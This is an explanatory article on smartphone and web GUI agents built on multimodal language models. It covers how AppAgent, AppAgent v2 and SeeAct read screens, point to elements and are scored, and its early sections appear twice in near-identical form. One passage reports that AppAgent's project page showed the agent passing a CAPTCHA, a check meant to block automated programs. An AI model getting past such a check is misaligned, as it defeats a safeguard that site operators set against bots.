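# Mobile and web GUI agents built on multimodal language models, from AppAgent, Mobile-Agent and SeeAct to 2026

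## What a screen-operating agent sees and does

A GUI agent is a program that completes a user's task by operating a graphical user interface (GUI), the screen of icons, buttons and text boxes through which people use software. It takes a request in ordinary language, reads the screen, taps or types, and reads the screen again. Since late 2023 researchers have mostly built such agents on multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. Early examples from December 2023 and January 2024 are AppAgent and Mobile-Agent, which operate smartphones, and SeeAct, which operates websites.

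Software can also control other software directly through program interfaces, which is usually simpler where it works. But many apps offer no such interface to outsiders, while nearly all have a screen. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) make this case for GUI agents in their survey, *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents*. The drawback is that designers made these screens for people, and each app arranges them differently.

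### One task, five actions

Suppose a user tells a phone agent, "Text Maria that I'm running ten minutes late." The agent takes a screenshot of the home screen and sends it to the model with the request and a list of permitted actions. The model outputs a tap on the Messages icon, and the agent performs it. A list of conversations appears. The agent takes a new screenshot, and the model selects Maria's name. On the third screen it selects the empty text box, on the fourth it supplies the words to type, and on the fifth it selects the arrow that sends the message. The sixth screenshot shows the message in the conversation, and the model returns a signal that the task is complete.

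The agent repeats this loop of observing, deciding and acting. Two details of the loop are harder than they look, and the first is keeping track of history. The text box is empty both before the agent types a message and after it sends it, so a model that received only the current screenshot might send the message twice. The agent therefore has to give the model some record of earlier steps. Resending every old screenshot uses many tokens and adds little, so in *GPT-4V in Wonderland*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023) had the model write a short running summary after each action.

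An agent must also recognize when a task is finished. It can stop too early because an unfinished task may look complete, as when a message has been typed but not sent. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) examined a sample of failures by *AutoDroid*, an Android agent that worked from text alone, and found that one typical cause was declaring a task finished because a particular element had appeared on the screen.

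The language model that does the reasoning is the agent's backbone. The prompts, tools, memory and division of roles around it make up the framework. Published scores depend on both. When *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) kept OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the backbone and changed only the framework, the share of tasks completed ranged from 4.7% to 42.7%.

### Pixels and structured descriptions

An agent can tell the model what is on the screen with a screenshot or a structured description. Android can supply a UI tree, a nested list of the screen's elements that exists mainly for screen readers, which read the screen aloud to blind users. Each entry gives an element's type, its exact position and size, whether it responds to a tap, and its text or a short description that the developer wrote. On the web, an agent can instead pull a list of links, buttons and fields from the page's HTML code.

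UI trees and screenshots have nearly opposite strengths. A UI tree gives the rectangle for "Maria", so the agent can tap its centre. With a screenshot, the model has to work out where the name is, and *A11y-Compressor* (2026) notes that image-based agents often do this imprecisely. But a screenshot keeps the layout and the pictures, while a flattened list of elements loses much of their spatial arrangement.

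The tree also lacks names for some elements. The send arrow in Maria's conversation has no text on it, so unless the developer wrote a description, the tree lists only an unnamed tappable rectangle. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, counted missing descriptions in AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of recorded phone tasks. About 43% of the elements that needed a description had none. The figure was 37% for tappable graphics without text and 73% for input controls such as text fields and switches, or 69% if the grey hint text inside a field counts as a name. These are upper bounds, because the tree doesn't distinguish meaningful images from decorative ones, which don't need descriptions. Even so, an agent that reads only the tree has to guess what many buttons do.

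Whole regions of the screen can also be missing. *Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that Android's tree omits web pages embedded in apps and anything an app draws directly onto a blank canvas. It adds that many websites also draw to a canvas, which leaves no HTML elements to list. Where the tree exists, it may be out of date or wrong, and *Tactile* (2026) describes controls that are listed as supporting an action but do not perform it reliably.

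The remaining problem is length. Wen and colleagues reported that the raw description of one Android screen took about 40,000 tokens, the word fragments a language model reads. AutoDroid shortened it by deleting invisible and purely structural elements, merging those that did the same thing, and rewriting the rest as a few lines of simplified HTML. Its prompts averaged 339 tokens, and there were 13 elements to choose from per screen instead of 36.

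Im and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same phone tasks with different descriptions of the screen, keeping the rest of the framework at its simplest setting.

| Input to GPT-4.1 | Single actions correct | Whole tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot only | 39.4% | 4.7% |
| Screenshot with outlined elements and recognised text | 69.2% | 16.1% |
| UI tree, as simplified HTML | 73.6% | 27.2% |
| Screenshot with numbered elements, plus UI tree | 74.7% | 32.7% |

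The tree alone beat the screenshot alone by a wide margin, and the two together did best. This result comes from one backbone, so it doesn't establish a general rule about screenshots. A model that is better at locating things on the screen would lose less without the tree.

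## What a screen-operating agent sees and does

A GUI agent is a program that completes a user's task by operating a graphical user interface (GUI), the icons, buttons and text boxes through which people use software. It takes a request in ordinary language, reads the screen, taps or types, and reads the screen again. Since late 2023, researchers have mostly built such agents on multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. Three early examples, all from December 2023 or January 2024, are AppAgent and Mobile-Agent, which operate smartphones, and SeeAct, which operates websites.

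Software can also communicate with other software directly, through program interfaces. But many apps offer no such interface to outsiders, while nearly all have a screen. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents*, a survey by Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), argues for GUI agents on this basis. The drawback is that designers made those screens for people, and each app arranges them differently.

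### One task, five actions

Suppose a user asks a phone agent to text Maria that they are running ten minutes late. The agent takes a screenshot of the home screen and sends it to the model with the request and a list of permitted actions. The model replies that the agent should tap the Messages icon, and the agent does so. A list of conversations appears. The agent takes a new screenshot, and the model picks Maria's name. On the third screen the model picks the empty text box, on the fourth it supplies the words to type, and on the fifth it picks the send arrow. A sixth screenshot shows the message in the conversation, and the model replies that the task is complete.

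The agent observes the screen, decides what to do, acts, and then observes again. One difficulty is keeping track of what it has already done. The text box is empty both before the agent types and after it sends, so a model that sees only the current screenshot might send the message twice. The agent therefore has to pass along some record of earlier steps. Resending every old screenshot uses many tokens and is mostly useless, so *GPT-4V in Wonderland* (Yan, Yang et al., 2023) had the model write a short running summary after each action instead.

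The agent must also recognize when to stop. A message that has been typed but not sent can look much like a completed task. *AutoDroid* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an Android agent that worked from text alone. In a sample of its failures, one typical cause was that the agent declared a task finished because a particular element had appeared on the screen.

An agent's backbone is the language model that does the reasoning, and its framework is the prompts, tools, memory and division of roles around that model. The distinction matters for reading any published score because the framework alone can change it. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) kept OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the backbone and changed only the framework, and the share of tasks completed ranged from 4.7% to 42.7%.

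### Pixels and structured descriptions

A screenshot is one way to show the model what is on the screen. The other is a structured description. On Android, this can be a UI tree, a nested list of the screen's elements. It exists mainly for screen readers, which read the screen aloud to blind users. Each entry gives an element's type, its exact rectangle, whether it responds to a tap, and its text or a short description that the developer wrote. On the web, an agent can extract a list of links, buttons and fields from the page's HTML code.

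In a UI tree, the name "Maria" comes with a rectangle, and the agent can tap its centre. With a screenshot, the model has to work out where the name is. *A11y-Compressor* (2026), a study of how to shorten screen descriptions, reports that image-based agents often do this imprecisely. But a screenshot keeps the pictures and the layout, while a tree or list loses much of the layout.

The send arrow in Maria's conversation has no text on it, so unless the developer wrote a description, the tree contains only an unlabeled tappable rectangle. In *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) counted how often this happens in AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of recorded phone tasks. About 43% of the elements that needed a description had none. The figure was 37% for tappable graphics without text and 73% for input controls such as text fields and switches, or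 69% if the hint text inside a field counts as a name. These are upper bounds because the tree doesn't distinguish meaningful images from decorative ones, but an agent that reads only the tree still has to guess what many buttons do.

Whole regions of the screen can be missing too. *Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) notes that Android's tree omits web pages embedded in apps and anything an app draws on a canvas. Many websites also draw content on a canvas, so the HTML has no elements to list for it. Where a tree exists, it may be stale or wrong. *Tactile* (2026), which describes an agent that relies on such data, reports controls that are listed as supporting an action but don't perform it reliably.

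Screen descriptions can also be too long. Wen and colleagues reported that the raw description of one Android screen took about 40,000 tokens, the word fragments a language model reads. AutoDroid shortened this by deleting elements with nothing to see or read, merging those that did the same thing, and rewriting the rest as a few lines of simplified HTML. Its prompts averaged 339 tokens, and the number of choices per screen fell from 36 to 13.

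Im and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same phone tasks with different descriptions of the screen and left the rest of the framework at its simplest setting.

| Input to GPT-4.1 | Single actions correct | Whole tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot only | 39.4% | 4.7% |
| Screenshot with outlined elements and recognised text | 69.2% | 16.1% |
| UI tree, as simplified HTML | 73.6% | 27.2% |
| Screenshot with numbered elements, plus UI tree | 74.7% | 32.7% |

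The tree alone beat the screenshot alone by a wide margin, and using both did better than either. But this result comes from one backbone model, and a model that is better at locating things would lose less without the tree. Screenshots also have the practical advantage of always being available. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans desktop, phone and web, uses only screenshots for its main results because its designers did not want to assume that every app supplies clean structured data.

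### From a decision to a tap

An agent's action space is the list of actions it is permitted to take. AutoDroid's was small. The model gave an element's number, "tap" or "input", and any text to type, and it gave the number −1 to report that the task was complete. Rawles and colleagues recorded gestures in a form closer to a finger's movement, with a start point and an end point anywhere on the screen. A tap in their data is a gesture whose two points nearly coincide. Separate actions cover typing, the back, home and enter buttons, and declaring the task complete or impossible.

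A small action space prevents nonsensical actions but also rules out some correct ones. When Rawles and colleagues tested a language model that could tap only on detected elements, a third of the test episodes contained at least one tap that the model could not express.

To carry out an instruction such as "tap the send button," an agent must find the exact element or coordinates it refers to, a step researchers call grounding. Models turned out to be much better at describing actions than at grounding them. Yan and colleagues tested GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available model with image input, on iPhone screenshots with one-step instructions. It described a correct action 91% of the time and selected the correct place on the screen 75% of the time. The two figures come from separate sets of about 55 instructions each, so the gap is only a rough measure. GPT-4V also had help with the selection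 test. Yan and colleagues had found it bad at estimating numerical coordinates, so they drew numbered labels on the screen for it to choose from.

Labeling the screen this way is called set-of-mark prompting. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the technique for images in general. Image-segmentation software first divides the picture into regions. A second routine then places a unique mark, usually a number, well inside each region, handling small regions first so that the marks do not overlap. The model can then answer "9" instead of producing coordinates, and the program looks up the location of region 9. On a phone, the labeled rectangles can come from the UI tree or from software that detects text and icons in the screenshot.

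If the detector misses the send arrow, the arrow gets no number, and the model cannot choose it. When a "+" icon was left unmarked, Yan and colleagues saw GPT-4V name a wrong mark instead. The technique also seems to have become less useful. In 2025, Im and colleagues found no meaningful gain from numbered labels over supplying the plain screenshot and the UI tree side by side. With the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the labels did worse (10.6% of tasks against 15.9%).

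Deciding and pointing are very different skills, so a designer can assign them to different components. In a planner-executor split, one component decides what to do next, and another works out or performs the concrete action. The planner might produce "open the conversation with Maria", and the executor would find and tap the right row. The designer can then use a strong general model for one job and a specialised one for the other. The split also adds a handover, where instructions can be ambiguous. If the planner writes "tap the icon at the top" and there are four icons in that row, the instruction doesn't identify which one to tap.

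### How researchers score an agent

In offline evaluation, a person first performs the task while software records every screen and action. Researchers then show the agent each recorded screen and check whether its choice matches the person's, without carrying out that choice on a phone. The step success rate is the share of steps in which the agent gets both the element and the operation right. Some studies, including AutoDroid, also count a task as complete when every step matches. Matching requires some tolerance, so Rawles and colleagues accepted a tap if its distance from the person's tap was within 14% of the screen's size, or if both taps fell inside the same element's enlarged rectangle.

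In online evaluation, the agent operates a running app or a live website and is scored by task success rate, the share of whole tasks that end in the right state, whatever route the agent takes. An agent that opens Contacts, finds Maria and messages her from there succeeds, although an offline test based on the Messages route would mark its first tap wrong.

Im and colleagues found that a step in their tasks had 2.95 valid actions on average. They ran one GPT-4.1 agent on a set of tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of live Android apps, and scored it in several ways. The agent scored 16% offline, when its actions were compared with a single recorded path, and 31% in the online test. Human judges who watched the runs gave it 32%. An offline score can therefore be about half of what an agent would achieve online, so an offline score for one agent isn't comparable with an online score for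 another.

Online tests also have drawbacks. AndroidWorld uses more than 17,000 lines of code to check 116 tasks, app updates and pop-ups can change the conditions between runs, and live interaction took about five times as long. Im and colleagues proposed a compromise that uses a recorded path with several acceptable actions marked at each step. The overall score on this test was 34%, close to the judges' score. On the most crowded screens, though, it was 48%, compared with 17% from the judges, because the test always returns the agent to the recorded path, which tends to be the shortest.

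Step and task figures also differ for a purely arithmetical reason. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the task, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 90% per step:

- the five-step message to Maria succeeds 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time
- a ten-step task succeeds 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time

To finish nine in ten of those ten-step tasks, the agent would need to be right about 99% of the time at each step.

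Real agents do not follow the formula exactly. The best GPT-4.1 configuration that Im and colleagues tested got 81% of actions right on tasks that averaged 8.2 steps. If errors were independent, about 18% of tasks would succeed, but 43% did. Part of the gap arises because task lengths vary, and short tasks succeed far more often than tasks of average length. The rest suggests that errors cluster in some tasks while others have none. In a live app or website, an agent can also recover from a mistake by pressing "back". The formula ignores this, and tests on recorded screens cannot measure it.

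### Before GPT-4V, and just after

Phones had assistants long before they had GUI agents. Siri and Google Assistant mostly work by calling functions that app developers have prepared. According to Wen and colleagues, a developer who wants Google Assistant to use a function must write code to expose it and then register it, and the assistant matches the user's sentence to one of the registered functions. If no one has registered a function for sending texts, the assistant cannot carry out a request like "text Maria". Companies also used scripts to automate work on screens, mainly software testing and repetitive office tasks, but a script follows fixed steps, so a redesigned menu can break it.

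Language models offered a way to avoid the hand-written part. *Enabling Conversational Interaction with Mobile UI using Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and Li, 2022) showed that a general text-only model, given a suitable prompt, could handle several kinds of question and command about a phone screen without training for each. AutoDroid extended the idea to whole tasks. Before taking requests, it explored an app by pressing buttons at random and had a language model summarise what each element led to. It then added the relevant hints to its prompts. With GPT-4, it chose 90.9% of actions correctly and completed 71.3% of 158 tasks in 13 open-source apps, as measured by offline matching. The completion rate fell as tasks grew longer.

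Rawles and colleagues released 715,000 recorded episodes of people carrying out instructions on emulated Android phones. The recordings contain screenshots and gestures but no UI tree. A model trained on them matched 73% of human actions on the standard test, while Google's PaLM 2, a general language model given a text description of each screen, matched 40% at best. Rawles and colleagues suggested next trying a multimodal model that takes in raw pixels and can touch any point on the screen.

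OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) system card*, dated 25 September 2023, announced that the company was making image input for GPT-4 broadly available. In *The Dawn of LMMs* (2023), a collection of early trials, researchers gave GPT-4V phone screenshots, a list of possible actions and the goal of buying an ergonomic keyboard for $50 to $100. Step by step, it proposed opening the Amazon app, searching, setting the price filter, choosing a product, adding it to the cart and going to the checkout. People carried out each action and took the next screenshot.

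Yan and colleagues then tested GPT-4V on 300 episodes from Android in the Wild. It matched 51% of human actions from images alone and 53% when also given a text description and its action history, compared with PaLM 2's 40% on a similar sample. The model trained on the recordings still did much better. But a small team could now build a phone agent that read the screen directly, without training data or the app developer's cooperation, and focus on the framework.

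## December 2023: AppAgent learns an app before using it

On 21 December 2023, three months after OpenAI began making GPT-4's image input broadly available, eight researchers at the Chinese internet company Tencent released the code for AppAgent, an Android agent built on GPT-4V. GPT-4V could already understand simple screens in popular apps. In *AppAgent*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) focused more on apps that are new or have unusual layouts. Training a model on recordings of each such app would take a lot of data, so they had the agent try out an app beforehand and keep written notes on what the app's buttons did.

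### Numbered elements and six actions

AppAgent runs on a computer connected to the phone. At each step it takes a screenshot and fetches the UI tree, which Android supplies as an XML file. It draws a semi-transparent number over each interactive element in the tree and sends the labeled picture to GPT-4V. This is set-of-mark prompting with the rectangles taken from the tree, so it needs no image-segmentation software. The model then chooses one of six commands:

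- tap(5) taps element 5
- long_press(5) holds element 5 for one second
- swipe(21, "up", "medium") swipes on element 21 in one of four directions, over a short, medium or long distance
- text("Hello") enters a whole string when the on-screen keyboard is open
- back() returns to the previous screen
- exit() ends the run

None of the commands contains screen coordinates. An element's number is valid for only one screenshot, so the send arrow might be element 7 now and element 12 on the next screen. To keep notes about an element, the program uses a more lasting identifier, the resource ID, which is an internal name that a developer can give an element. If the element has none, the program combines its class, size and content.

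### Writing the document

Exploration starts with a task from the user, such as sending a text message. The agent acts on an interface element, and GPT-4V compares the screenshots from before and after to infer what the element does. The agent adds this description to a document of notes about the app. If it uses the same element again, the model revises the entry using the old entry and the new screenshots. When the agent lands on a page that has little to do with the app's purpose, such as an advertisement, it goes back. Exploration ends when the agent completes the task or reaches 40 steps, the cap set by Zhang and colleagues.

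Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AppAgent v2*, a later version of the system, printed their prompt for comparing the screenshots. It gives the model four verdicts to choose from:

- BACK, if the action was a wrong turn and the agent should return to the previous screen
- INEFFECTIVE, if the action had no effect
- CONTINUE, if something changed but the task did not move forward
- SUCCESS, if the task did move forward

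The model also describes the element in every case except INEFFECTIVE, so the agent can learn something from a wrong turn. (The main text of the paper gives a stricter rule, under which only actions that help with the task earn an entry.)

Another prompt requires descriptions to be general and one or two sentences long. If tapping a row opens the chat with John, the entry has to leave John out, because the same kind of row will open the chat with Maria. In the two sample entries below for a messaging app, the first description is the prompt's own example, and the rest is invented for illustration.

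| Element | Action | Description |
|---|---|---|
| conversation_row | tap | "Tapping this area will navigate the user to the chat window." |
| send_button | tap | Tapping this element sends the text in the message box. |

The entry for the send arrow is probably the more useful of the two, because the UI tree often lacks the developer's description of the arrow and exploration can supply one. But the agent has to press the arrow to find out what it does, which sends someone a message.

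AutoDroid, the earlier text-only agent, explored apps by pressing buttons at random. AppAgent explores by following a task, which concentrates its steps on elements that matter, but its document covers only what it used along the way.

A person can also demonstrate a task similar to the ones the agent will face. The program shows the screen with its elements numbered, the person types an action and an element's number at the computer, and GPT-4V writes entries for the elements the person used. Demonstrations keep irrelevant pages out of the document and can cover complicated functions that the agent would have trouble discovering alone.

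### Using the document

Once the document exists, the agent can take requests. At each step the program finds the entries for elements on the current screen and adds them to the prompt, beside the labeled screenshot, the task and a summary of earlier actions. The model then produces four short pieces of text. For the message to Maria, the step that sends it might look like this:

| Part | Model's output |
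|---|---|
| Observation | The chat with Maria is open, and the message is in the text box. |
| Thought | The message has not been sent. According to the document, tapping element 7 sends it. |
| Action | tap(7) |
| Summary | I opened the chat with Maria, typed the message and sent it. |

The summary goes into the next prompt as the agent's working memory. It leaves out the number 7, which may belong to a different element on the next screen.

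Li and colleagues printed a version of this prompt in which the model must rely mainly on the document and treat its own reading of the screen as secondary. A mistaken entry in the document could therefore override a correct guess. Zhang and colleagues recommend, in the instructions that accompany the code, looking through the document and correcting bad entries by hand.

### The test on 45 tasks

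Zhang and colleagues tested the agent online in working apps, running on GPT-4. The 45 tasks came from nine of the apps: Google Maps, Twitter, Telegram, YouTube, Spotify, Yelp, Gmail, Temu and Clock. A run counted as a failure if it had not finished after ten steps. The task counts below correspond to the percentages they reported.

| Pointing method | Document | Tasks completed | Success rate | Reward | Steps per completed task |
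|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | None | 1 | 2.2% | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Numbered elements | None | 22 | 48.9% | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Numbered elements | From self-exploration | 33 | 73.3% | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Numbered elements | From demonstrations | 38 | 84.4% | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Numbered elements | Written by hand | 43 | 95.6% | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Numbering the interface elements raised the number of tasks the agent completed from 1 to 22, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to GPT-4's trouble with producing accurate coordinates. Compared with numbering alone, self-exploration added 11 tasks and demonstrations added 16. A hand-written document added 21, matching the gain from numbering, but a person has to write it.

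The hand-written document is useful mainly as an upper bound. The agent's notes from its own exploration produced about half the gain that the hand-written document did, and notes from demonstrations produced about three quarters. Zhang and colleagues call the automatically generated documents comparable to the hand-written one. That seems fair for demonstrations (38 tasks completed, against 43 with the hand-written document) but generous for self-exploration (33 tasks).

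The agent succeeded more often after demonstrations than after self-exploration, but earned a lower reward, 4.7 against 5.1. The reward is higher the closer the agent's final screen is to the goal, so a failed run can still earn partial credit. The agent may have stopped further from the goal when it failed after demonstrations, perhaps because a document based on a few demonstrated paths gives little help once the agent strays from them. The difference in success is only five tasks out of 45, which could easily be chance, so the test does not show which way of learning is better.

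In successful runs, the agent with self-written notes averaged 4.4 steps, compared with 6.9 for the agent with no document, even though it completed more tasks. It probably wasted fewer taps finding its way around.

A bigger uncertainty is how new the test tasks were to the agent. Exploration requires a task, and the paper does not state which tasks the agent explored with or how closely they resembled the 45 test tasks. If they were very similar, part of the gain came from practising the test tasks. An agent that has practised setting an alarm should be better at setting alarms, but that is a weaker result than learning the Clock app.

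### Editing photographs in Lightroom

Zhang and colleagues left the image editor Adobe Lightroom out of the main test because image editing has no clear end point. Instead, they gave the agent five images with flaws such as low contrast or overexposure and told it to "fix this image until it looks good to you". The instruction didn't name the flaw, so the model had to identify it from the image. People then ranked the results from three versions of the agent.

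| Document | Average rank (1 is best) | Editing tools used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 2.4 |
| From demonstrations | 1.95 | 5.8 |
| Written by hand | 1.75 | 4.0 |

Judges with no preference among the three versions would give each an average rank of 2. The versions with a document ranked better than the one without, but not by much, and five images is a very small sample. The version that used the most tools came second. The document did clearly change how much of Lightroom the agent used.

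### What the approach costs

Exploring each app takes time and money. According to the code's instructions, one exchange with GPT-4V costs around $0.03. An exploration step needs at least two exchanges, one to choose the action and one to judge it, so a full 40 steps would cost about $2.40. A ten-step task afterwards would cost about $0.30. Exploration is affordable for an app that someone uses every day but hard to justify for one they open twice a year. A user can skip exploration and run the agent without a document, and other researchers later tested AppAgent that way.

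Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent working through the screen can adapt when an app's interface changes. Tapping and swiping still work after a change, but the document may not, because it records what the buttons did in the version the agent explored. An update that renames or resizes elements could also break the link between an element and its entry. Zhang and colleagues also count privacy as an advantage, because the agent needs no deep access to the phone's system. However, each step sends a screenshot of whatever is on the phone to the company that runs the model.

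The reliance on XML is a more immediate limit, because the model cannot tap an element that is missing from the UI tree. Twelve days after the release, the team added an optional grid that the agent can lay over the screen to tap or swipe anywhere. The grid brings back a coarse form of coordinates when numbering fails. AppAgent also has no command for multi-finger gestures, so it cannot pinch to zoom in on a map.

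### AppAgent v2 adds text recognition and a searchable document

AppAgent v2 followed in August 2024, and Zhang and colleagues announced a second successor, AppAgentX, in March 2025. Li and colleagues designed v2 largely to address the XML problem, which is worst in video players, games and other apps that draw their own controls.

AppAgent v2 still starts from the UI tree. If none of the numbered elements will do, it uses the screenshot. Text-recognition software finds the words, a detection model finds the icons, and the program numbers both. Li and colleagues kept this as a fallback because the agent can't tell from a picture whether an icon responds to a tap, and may waste steps on decorations.

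The action space grew from six commands to eight. The agent can now press the home button to move between apps in one task and wait two seconds for a screen to load. It can also tap an element by its visible text, as in TapButton('hat').

The document also changed in v2. The first version could find an entry only by matching an element's identifier, which fails for elements that the tree does not list. In v2 an entry also stores the element's text, color, shape and position. The program converts each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and retrieves the closest match to the resource ID or the recognized text on the screen. It can also update entries while carrying out a user's task, whereas the first version wrote them only during exploration. The program keeps a separate list of actions that turn out to be irrelevant and feeds it back to the model.

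Li and colleagues also added a safety check that hands control to the user before a step involving a password, a payment or other private information. The user types "finish" to let the agent resume. Tencent had been less cautious about what the first version should do by itself. The project page for that version, *AppAgent* (2023), included a video of the agent passing a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated programs.

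On AppAgent's own 45 tasks, v2 completed 38 (84.4%) after exploring by itself and 42 (93.3%) after a person guided the exploration, compared with 33 and 38 for the first version. Li and colleagues took the older figures from the original paper, so the comparison spans eight months in which both the apps and OpenAI's models changed. They also did not test the new features separately, so it is unclear how much the text recognition contributed.

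Li and colleagues also ran v2 on AutoDroid's 158 tasks, where v2 without a document did better than AutoDroid with its memory. The comparison is loose because AutoDroid's score came from matching recorded actions, while v2 operated apps in an emulator, sometimes in different versions. Where an app no longer offered a function, they substituted a similar one if they could, such as sorting files by name instead of by date, and otherwise counted the task as a failure.

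AppAgent v2, again without a document, completed all 33 tasks in Mobile-Eval, a test set from the Mobile-Agent project. Mobile-Agent completed 28. Most of these tasks are short and take place in apps such as Gmail and YouTube. Li and colleagues note that GPT-4 handles well-known apps well and struggles with obscure ones, which is the best argument for exploring an app first. But both papers measured the benefit of exploration in well-known apps, where it is least necessary.

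A better document could only partly fix some of the agent's remaining failures. The agent sometimes confused its own numeric labels with the app's numbers. It also could not find controls that stay hidden until someone touches the screen, such as the one that speeds up a video.

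## January 2024: SeeAct separates deciding from pointing on web pages

When AppAgent tapped the wrong thing, its scores didn't show whether GPT-4V had chosen a bad action or had chosen a good one and then named the wrong number. SeeAct, a web agent from Ohio State University, has GPT-4V choose the action and point to its target in separate turns, so researchers can check each step. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) found in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* that the model was fairly good at deciding what to do on a web page but much worse at pointing to where to do it, the step the title calls grounding.

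### Mind2Web and MindAct

The test tasks came from *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from the same university with 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites for travel, shopping, entertainment and other everyday purposes. Paid workers thought up the tasks and carried them out in a browser while software saved every page and action. Each task consists of a goal, and the agent has to work out the steps. The recorded solutions averaged 7.3 actions.

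The size of the pages was a problem for any language model. An average page had 1,135 elements, and about 580 remained after Deng and colleagues removed those that were invisible or carried no meaning. By comparison, AutoDroid's phone screens offered 36 choices before any simplification.

Deng and colleagues built a text-only baseline, MindAct, that deals with this in two stages. A small language model trained on Mind2Web scores every element against the task and the earlier actions and keeps the top 50. A larger model then chooses among those 50 through multiple-choice questions, each listing five elements and a "none" option. If it picks elements in more than one question, those elements go into a new round, until one is left or the model has rejected them all.

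The small model, or ranker, includes the correct element among its 50 candidates in 85% to 89% of steps. In the other steps, the larger model can't succeed because the correct element isn't on the list. SeeAct uses the same ranker, so it has the same limit.

Mind2Web has three test sets, meant to be increasingly unfamiliar to a model trained on the rest of the data. They contain new tasks on familiar sites, tasks on new sites, and tasks in new domains. The best version of MindAct used FLAN-T5-XL, an openly available language model that Deng and colleagues trained on about 1,000 of the recorded tasks. This version got 52.0% of steps right on new tasks, 38.9% on new sites and 39.6% in new domains, but completed only about 5% of whole tasks at best.

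For SeeAct, Zheng and colleagues matched the recorded pages with screenshots and had people check that each page had rendered correctly. They released the cleaned dataset as Multimodal-Mind2Web, which has 1,013 test tasks.

### Deciding from a screenshot

Zheng and colleagues write the agent's choice at step *t* as

*a*ₜ = π(*s*ₜ, *T*, {*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁})

Here *s*ₜ is the current page (its HTML and screenshot), *T* is the task, and the braces contain the actions so far. The policy π is the rule that determines the next action from these inputs. In SeeAct, the policy is GPT-4V with its prompts and the code around it.

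An action is a triplet (*e*, *o*, *v*) of element, operation and value. If the task is to rent a truck at the lowest rate and the agent has already filled in the search form, the next action is ("Find Your Truck" button, click, none). Typing a date would be (date box, type, 12/10/2023).

SeeAct takes two turns to produce the triplet. In the first, GPT-4V receives the task, the earlier actions and the screenshot, but no HTML. SeeAct prompts it to identify the page, review the earlier actions, check what they changed, and then describe one next action in words. For the truck, it might answer that the user should move the cursor over the "Find Your Truck" button and click. Simple text processing can extract the operation and value from this sentence. Finding the element is more difficult, and SeeAct leaves it for the second turn.

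One reason to choose actions from a screenshot is that it takes far fewer tokens than HTML. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a page with 423 elements, which takes 186,490 tokens as HTML and 1,445 as an image. This 129-to-1 ratio somewhat overstates the screenshot's advantage, since an agent like MindAct never sends the raw HTML to its larger model. But MindAct shortens its input by discarding most of the page, while the screenshot keeps all of it.

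The screenshot can also show what the agent's written action history leaves out. In one recorded task, the site had filled in a drop-off date automatically, and no earlier action mentioned it. A "No" button was also selected, but the history did not show this because the button contained no text. GPT-4V identified both from the screenshot and chose the right next step.

### Three ways to find the button

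In the first method, element attributes, GPT-4V outputs the type of the element and the exact words on it, here "button" and "Find Your Truck". A program then searches the page's HTML for a match, and the model picks one if there are several. The method fails when an element has no text or its text belongs to a neighbouring element. In the first version of the paper, this method got only 4.7%, 9.7% and 15.3% of steps right on the three test sets.

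The second method, textual choices, follows MindAct. The ranker picks 50 candidates, and GPT-4V receives them in groups of up to 17. Each candidate has a letter and a snippet of its HTML. GPT-4V answers with the letter of the option that matches its own description, such as "H", or says that none fits. This works well for "Find Your Truck" as long as there is only one such button. Zheng and colleagues show a page with three identical "Schedule" buttons that the model can't tell apart from their HTML. GPT-4V tended to choose the first.

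The third method, image annotation, is a form of set-of-mark prompting. SeeAct draws red boxes around the same 50 candidates on the screenshot, with a number at the bottom left of each box, and GPT-4V answers with the number beside "Find Your Truck". Zheng and colleagues also tried using letters instead of numbers and moving the labels to the bottom centre. GPT-4V did best with numbers at the bottom left, but got only 24.3% of steps right in that trial.

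For comparison, Zheng and colleagues also had a person read GPT-4V's description and identify the element it meant. This setup, which they call oracle grounding, comes close to measuring the decision alone, because a clear description of the right button now leads to a click on that button.

| Grounding method | New tasks | New sites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered labels on the screenshot | 20.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
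| Textual choices | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| A person (oracle) | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

These are step success rates from offline evaluation. Zheng and colleagues ran some of their methods on only 30 tasks per test set, so a difference of two or three points means little, but the differences between the rows are much larger.

Dividing the upper rows by the bottom one roughly estimates the share of good decisions that the agent follows by pointing to the right element. That share is between half and two thirds with textual choices, and between a fifth and two fifths with numbered labels.

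In the bottom row, more than a third of steps failed even when a person did the pointing. Yan and colleagues had found that GPT-4V described a correct action for 91% of one-step instructions on phone screens. Choosing the next step of a long task is harder than following a single instruction, and the web test also counts only the recorded action as correct.

Training on Mind2Web still helped with new tasks on familiar websites. FLAN-T5-XL, retrained for this comparison, got 53.5% of steps right on these tasks, compared with 39.1% for SeeAct with textual choices. In new domains, FLAN-T5-XL fell to 38.9%, slightly below SeeAct. In SeeAct, an unfamiliar site was a handicap only for the ranker, because GPT-4V had no training on Mind2Web.

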